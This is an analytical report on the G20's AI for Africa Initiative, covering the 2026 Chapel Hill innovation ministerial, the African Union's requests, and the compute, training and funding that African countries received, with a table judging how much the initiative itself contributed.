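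The Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The local television station ABC11 expected delegates from 19 countries and "two global regions", presumably the EU and the AU (*G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026)). Japan sent its industry minister, according to a Jiji Press report in Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). China sent a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, who also met the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Speakers came from companies including Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind.

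The ministers agreed a statement under six headings, from workforce training to supply chains. It came with the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a set of aims for each stage of a technology's life. Under the principles, governments should fund basic research, give companies supervised settings for testing products, and apply each sector's existing rules before writing new ones. They should also consider the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the United States proposed the principles and that they are not binding. It also reports a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such sentence.

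The second product, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, is a one-page pledge form published by the U.S. Department of Commerce. Companies, universities and research bodies that sign it promise to invest in training workers for jobs that use AI, "on a voluntary basis", but the form sets no sums or dates. Signatories also support a list of objectives in which the G20 (2026) encourages members to share information on how AI is changing occupations. Since the compact is itself voluntary, Washington's objection to the Johannesburg agenda was evidently not that it was voluntary.

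In the statement, the G20 ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. The Cape Town text also said that each jurisdiction may regulate AI as it sees fit, so this is less of a break with 2025 than it may appear. But paragraph 47 used "sovereign" to describe Africa's own means of building and running AI, which a country can lack even with full control of its AI rules, for example if it owns no data centres.

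In the statement, the ministers mention neither Africa nor the AI for Africa Initiative, but they acknowledge "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". A supporter could argue that this previous work includes the initiative, though the Americans would probably disagree, given their view of the Johannesburg summit. In any case, a general acknowledgement gives the initiative no money or staff.

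Several elements of the initiative appear in another form. The ministers want high-quality data, secure networks, high-performance computing and skilled staff, but so that members can improve their own public services. The Carolina Principles also encourage voluntary partnerships and capacity building that account for different stages of technological development. The text contains no request for richer members to pay for computing power in poorer countries.

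Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, so 20 is the number left without South Africa, though Lutnick may only have been thinking of the forum's name. The ministers' opening words, "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", are close to those used in Johannesburg. By the standard the embassy set in 2025, a text that lacks one member's agreement is not a G20 consensus, so neither the Johannesburg declaration nor the Chapel Hill text qualifies. The Americans did apply that standard to members who attended. When China withheld support from four paragraphs at the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, they issued the text as a Chair's Statement.

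### What the African Union sought

With South Africa excluded, the AU was the only African member taking part. At a preparatory retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in April, its sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, said that the exclusion risked undermining the G20's inclusive, consensus-based principles, according to the African Union's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026). AI is not among the AU's six standing priorities for the G20, which are Agenda 2063, reform of international financial institutions, farming, a just energy transition, continental trade, and a combined item on credit ratings, vaccines and pandemics.

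The AU took up AI in the Innovation Working Group. According to *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States' G20 Presidency* (Alfaro-Pelico, 2026), the AU tried to shift the discussion from faster technology to whether African countries could absorb it. It argued that AI in African clinics or farming needs steady electricity, affordable connections, local datasets and tests in many languages before it needs the most advanced models. It asked for flexible intellectual property rules, supervised testing schemes for new products and technical standards that small firms can meet.

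Some of this is in the Chapel Hill texts. They recommend supervised testing, support helping developing countries run intellectual property systems, and call for standards-making open enough for small firms to take part in trade. The Americans may have wanted much of that anyway. The texts omit local datasets, multilingual tests and electricity supply, which were closer to the purpose of the AI for Africa Initiative. Alfaro-Pelico's account of the AU's requests doesn't mention the initiative by name.

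He attributes the AU's difficulty to having too few specialists to defend its positions line by line in working groups that meet at the same time. The retreat was also meant to produce a roadmap for the year, but by early September the AU did not appear to have published one.

### Miami and the British presidency

At a session of the sherpas' talks on the Miami declaration, held in Washington at the end of June, American negotiators pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender, according to two delegates cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The negotiators wanted to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and trade. The draft may have changed since.

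The United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. Belobe said the AU was looking forward to "the restoration of regular order" under the British presidency, and South Africa expects to return. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that Roelf Meyer, South Africa's ambassador in Washington, said in October that his government was already talking to the British. None of this commits the United Kingdom to the AI for Africa Initiative. South Africa could at least ask for paragraph 47 to be reaffirmed, but the United States will still be a member, and a joint text in 2027 would again need it to consent or be willing to let the passage stand.

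## What African countries have received since

In the AI for Africa Initiative's first 14 months, to December 2026, African countries gained some computing power, a few training schemes and several large funding pledges, but almost none of this came under the initiative's name.

### The shortage

The gap in computing power is large, though the figures are rough. In April 2025 Opp and Massally wrote that only 5% of Africa's AI talent had adequate computing power, and that 1% had it on their own premises. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure from November 2026 that put Africa's share of the world's AI data centres below 1%. The continent's share of computing power may be even smaller, because one large American site can hold more chips than many small ones.

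A commonly cited figure is that 0.02% of internet content is in African languages. It appears in T20 South Africa's *AI and Africa*, a July 2025 commentary from the G20's network of think tanks, which also puts Africa's share of global AI research and development below 1%. The commentary gives no source for either number, so they are only a guide to scale. *AI and Africa* also reports that many African universities lack AI programmes, but it gives no number of graduates. BMZ Digital.Global gives percentages for Africa's share of AI spending, also without a source.

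### The initiative's own record

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a secretariat, budget, membership list, work plan or progress report for the initiative. There is also no public sign that the "AI for Africa Fund" under discussion at the launch has opened. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* (2025) described a platform for sharing computing power and datasets but did not explain how to join it.

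The initiative's sponsors, the African Union and South Africa, each had an occasion to mention it but didn't. In April 2026 the African Union issued a statement on its G20 plans that reviewed South Africa's presidency but left out the initiative. On 18 November Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, South Africa's Minister in the Presidency, told reporters in California that the country was "not starting from scratch" on AI. She cited an AI institute launched in 2022, AI-enabled surgery and language technology at the University of Limpopo, and said Ramaphosa had given the government 90 days to move from commitments to implementation. SAnews' report of her remarks, *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026), doesn't mention the G20 initiative.

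Some help may have gone unreported, because governments can lend experts or computing time without announcing it, and the AU publishes little about its G20 work. In an Institute for Security Studies analysis republished by allAfrica (2026), the institute's Priyal Singh said that the Malabo retreat produced the roadmap, which the AU seems not to have released. A colleague of Singh's said that South Africa was helping to organise the AU's G20 meetings, so the two sponsors still have a way to work on the initiative together.

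The finance ministries' framework for Africa, which leaders welcomed at the same summit, is much better equipped than the AI initiative. According to SAIIA's *G20 Africa Engagement Framework* (2026), it has two dedicated posts at South Africa's National Treasury, a yearly consultation with the AU and a yearly report to G20 ministers. An interim review is due in 2028 and a final report in 2030. South Africa could have created similar posts for AI in its communications ministry without American consent, so the boycott can't fully explain why the AI initiative has no visible staff.

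### Compute

Private companies have supplied most of the new computing power. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs an "AI factory" in Cape Town, a data centre that it built to Nvidia's specifications. According to Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (2026), the site has more than 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It is the largest of the African AI installations whose chip counts are readily available.

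Cassava plans to expand well beyond Cape Town. It wants 12,000 GPUs at five African sites, and 40,000 by 2030. The 12,000-GPU expansion would cost $720m, according to New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). Ziaad Suleman, who heads the company in South Africa and Botswana, called the 40,000 target an aspiration that would depend on customers and on changes in chip technology. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Cassava was seeking up to $1bn, mostly for chips, from investors in the United States and the Middle East. The talks may not lead to a deal, and Cassava declined to comment.

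Other projects are at different stages:

- In September 2026 Vodafone Egypt and Cassava launched Egypt's first AI factory, which rents GPU time to government bodies and businesses, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*.
- Three companies announced a South African AI cloud with more than 400 recent Nvidia GPUs in August, as Moyo (2026) wrote in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*.
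- Nvidia confirmed plans for a 500-megawatt AI factory near Casablanca, Morocco, according to Whitehead (2026), in *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*.
- MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, has set up a data-centre venture with an investor from the United Arab Emirates and plans sites in South Africa and Nigeria, Popa reports.

Cape Town is still tiny beside the sites where leading companies train their models. Boyd Chislett, the head of Africa Data Centres, told a conference in November that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that this would still be relatively small by American standards. He gave no chip count for an American site, but his figures allow a rough comparison by power:

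- 100 megawatts divided by 40,000 GPUs is 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU.
- At that rate, Cape Town's 2,000 GPUs need about 5 megawatts.
- A one-gigawatt campus, the scale at which the largest American developers now build, would hold about 400,000 GPUs. That is 200 times as many as Cape Town and ten times Cassava's hope for the whole continent.

The cost is just as prohibitive. Cassava's $720m for 12,000 GPUs comes to $60,000 each, so 400,000 would cost $24bn at that price. These are estimates, because newer chips are faster and draw more power, and the $720m may cover more than chips and buildings.

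Africa can benefit from a smaller campus than that, because a university adapting an existing model to Hausa needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model from scratch. But the Cape Town site is already full, and Bannier was told that Cassava's AI factories had filled sooner than expected. Cassava also sells its capacity commercially, so more chips in Africa won't by themselves give access to researchers who can't pay.

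### Data and skills

Data is the area with the least documented progress, and no dataset seems to have appeared under the initiative's name. According to BMZ Digital.Global, German and South African officials discussed AI in South African languages during the Cape Town conference, but as part of their existing cooperation. The conditions the chair set for language data in Cape Town, local ownership and fair payment, therefore remain untested.

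Skills training has done better, partly because it is cheap. The two projects most clearly linked to the initiative are British. On 1 October 2025, the day after the launch, the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* described them as "responding to" the initiative.

One thing African countries have received is a research centre at the University of Cape Town, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace. It will train researchers and policymakers and develop tools for detecting AI risks in several African languages. Britain and Canada support it through a multi-year grant, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, which leads the hub jointly with the university. The amount isn't in any of the announcements. The hub belongs to AI for Development (AI4D), a British and Canadian programme that already supported about a dozen laboratories.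 A Canadian official called the hub "one of 13" in UCT News' *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025).

The other is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will fund experiments to find out which AI tools help people. It has £2.75m, including £1m from Britain's foreign ministry. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the philanthropic funder Community Jameel are partners. J-PAL (2025), the research network that will carry out much of the work, says the alliance covers Asia as well as Africa, so African countries will receive only part of the money. At Cassava's price, £1m would buy about 20 GPUs. This comparison is a little unfair to a research project, but it suggests how small the British contribution is relative to the shortage of compute.

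UNESCO's advisory facility, TPAF, also falls under skills. In the week of the Johannesburg summit, WeeTracker described it as a web-based resource that UNESCO had yet to roll out, and named no country that had used it.

The most accessible training came from elsewhere. In September 2026 the African Development Bank, UNDP, Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for governments, launched free, self-paced courses on AI for African public officials. Enrolment is open. Stanford University and Italy's SDA Bocconi developed the courses, while Google and Apolitical provide the platform and content. The Bank's announcement, *UNGA81* (allAfrica, 2026), describes the training as a first step in carrying out a Bank report on AI and productivity.

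Two further agreements have produced few results that outsiders can count. In February 2026, the AU Commission and Google signed a memorandum based on the AU's own AI and digital strategies (CIO Africa, *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity*, 2026). South Africa and China were still preparing an AI talent centre at the end of November (Whitehead, *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre*, 2026).

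### Money

The largest pledge at a G20 event came from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a G20 member and attended the Johannesburg summit as a guest. It announced $1bn there for AI infrastructure and services across Africa, according to SceneNow's *$1B African AI Infrastructure Expansion Unveiled by UAE at G20 Summit*. The announcement is not evidence that any of the money has reached a project.

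The B20, the G20's business forum, announced a $100m Digital Inclusion Fund for African startups. It would combine commercial money with money on easier terms to reduce private investors' risk. In late November 2025 the organisers were still looking for the main investors and had not opened applications. The fund also covers payments, education, health and farming technology, so AI companies would have to compete for a share.

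The largest funding target is that of the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and UNDP launched with partners in Nairobi in February 2026. They hoped to mobilise up to $10bn and create up to 40 million jobs by 2035, according to Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026). By October the jobs figure was 25 million, and UNDP (2026) wrote of "orchestrating" $1bn a year, meaning arranging money from governments, development banks and investors. The partners were still inviting those funders to join, and planned to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

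UNDP also runs the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with Italy's industry ministry. The G7, a group of rich democracies, endorsed the hub, which UNDP and Italy were already working on in 2024, before South Africa's G20 presidency began. In June 2026, African AI companies signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European businesses under the hub, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna*.

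### Whether the initiative made the difference

The main items fall into three groups by their connection to the initiative.

| Item | Amount | Who pays | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under the initiative's name** | | | |
| Launch conference, Cape Town | Not stated | South Africa hosted, with UNESCO's support | Held in 2025 |
| **In the same G20 texts, or launched at G20 events** | | | |
| TPAF | Not stated | UNESCO runs it | Set up; use by countries unclear |
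| AI safety hub, Cape Town | Not stated | Britain and Canada | Funded |
| AI Evidence Alliance | £2.75m | Britain (£1m) and partners | Funded |
| B20 Digital Inclusion Fund | $100m | Main investors not settled in November 2025 | Announced |
| UAE pledge | $1bn | United Arab Emirates | Announced |
| **Begun independently** | | | |
| Cassava's Cape Town site | Not stated separately | Cassava | Running, and full |
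| Cassava's wider expansion | $720m plan; up to $1bn sought | Cassava; outside investors in talks | Partly running |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Not stated | UNDP and Italy lead it | Running |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10bn by 2035 | Funders still to join | Announced |
| Training for public officials | Free to users | Google and Apolitical supply it | Running |

A supporter could say that the initiative gave direction to work by others and was never meant to own projects. South Africa proposed it in December 2024, before most of these projects became public. The African Development Bank and UNDP, the organisations behind AI 10 Billion, were both knowledge partners of the Task Force, so they knew the proposal well. The Bank's plan for AI 10 Billion is based on data, compute, skills, trust and capital, which overlaps with paragraph 47. Britain said that it was responding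 to the initiative.

The dates mostly support the opposite view, that the work would have happened anyway. In April 2025, when South Africa was still looking for partners, Opp and Massally described Cassava's agreement with Nvidia as recent. The Bank's list of needs comes from its own June 2025 report, three months before the launch. Nearly every plan for AI in Africa names compute, data and skills, so the overlap with paragraph 47 is weak evidence of influence. Investors also have their own reasons. Popa suggests that Gulf investors may want to spread their risk after data centres in the Gulf became targets in the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran.

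Even in the British case, South Africa's G20 presidency probably influenced when and where the funders made their announcement more than whether they spent the money. The announcement came a day after the initiative's launch, which was too little time for officials to design a scheme with several funders. They may have planned it with the initiative in mind, since South Africa had been promoting the idea for months. But IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* presents the work as an expansion of the existing programme, announced on the margins of the G20 meetings.

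The evidence supports a small effect of the initiative on publicity and timing, but does not show any effect on computing power. A funder's statement that it had begun or enlarged a project because of the initiative would be stronger evidence. The UAE's pledge could change this assessment if the money arrives and UAE officials connect it to paragraph 47.

### Control of foreign-financed infrastructure

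African governments also worry about who will control what foreign money pays for. In California in November 2026, Ramaphosa said that South Africa could not merely consume technologies "controlled elsewhere, particularly in the northern hemisphere", according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). At Stanford University a few days later, he welcomed data centres, including those Amazon and Google are building in South Africa, provided foreign partners help to develop local skills and businesses (Xinhua, *South Africa seeks bigger role in global AI value chain*, 2026). In *Beyond photo ops*, the journalist Tlhabi (2026) wanted any deals from the trip to protect sovereignty, jobs and data.

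Building data centres in Africa addresses part of the worry. The T20 commentary recommends African computing hubs partly to reduce reliance on foreign servers. Even if its investors are foreign, a data centre in Cape Town comes under South African law, employs people there and can serve local customers. African governments have offered far less money than Cassava is seeking, so refusing foreign investment could mean fewer chips.

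But location is only one part of control. Cassava has an African founder, yet it depends on Nvidia for chips and may soon depend on American and Gulf investors for growth. Investors with a large enough stake could influence its prices and decide which customers it serves first. In Egypt, Cassava is working with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric on a $1bn project that includes the country's first "sovereign" AI data centre. Foreign influence is also a concern in training, where Google helps to teach the officials who may later buy or regulate its products.

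In Cape Town, Haddadi had called for Africans to protect their data as a strategic asset and turn their knowledge into African-owned intellectual property. But paragraph 47 is worded so loosely that even a foreign-owned data centre on African soil could count as "sovereign". For now, each contract sets its own terms, including who owns the data, which country's courts settle disputes and how much computing time local universities receive.
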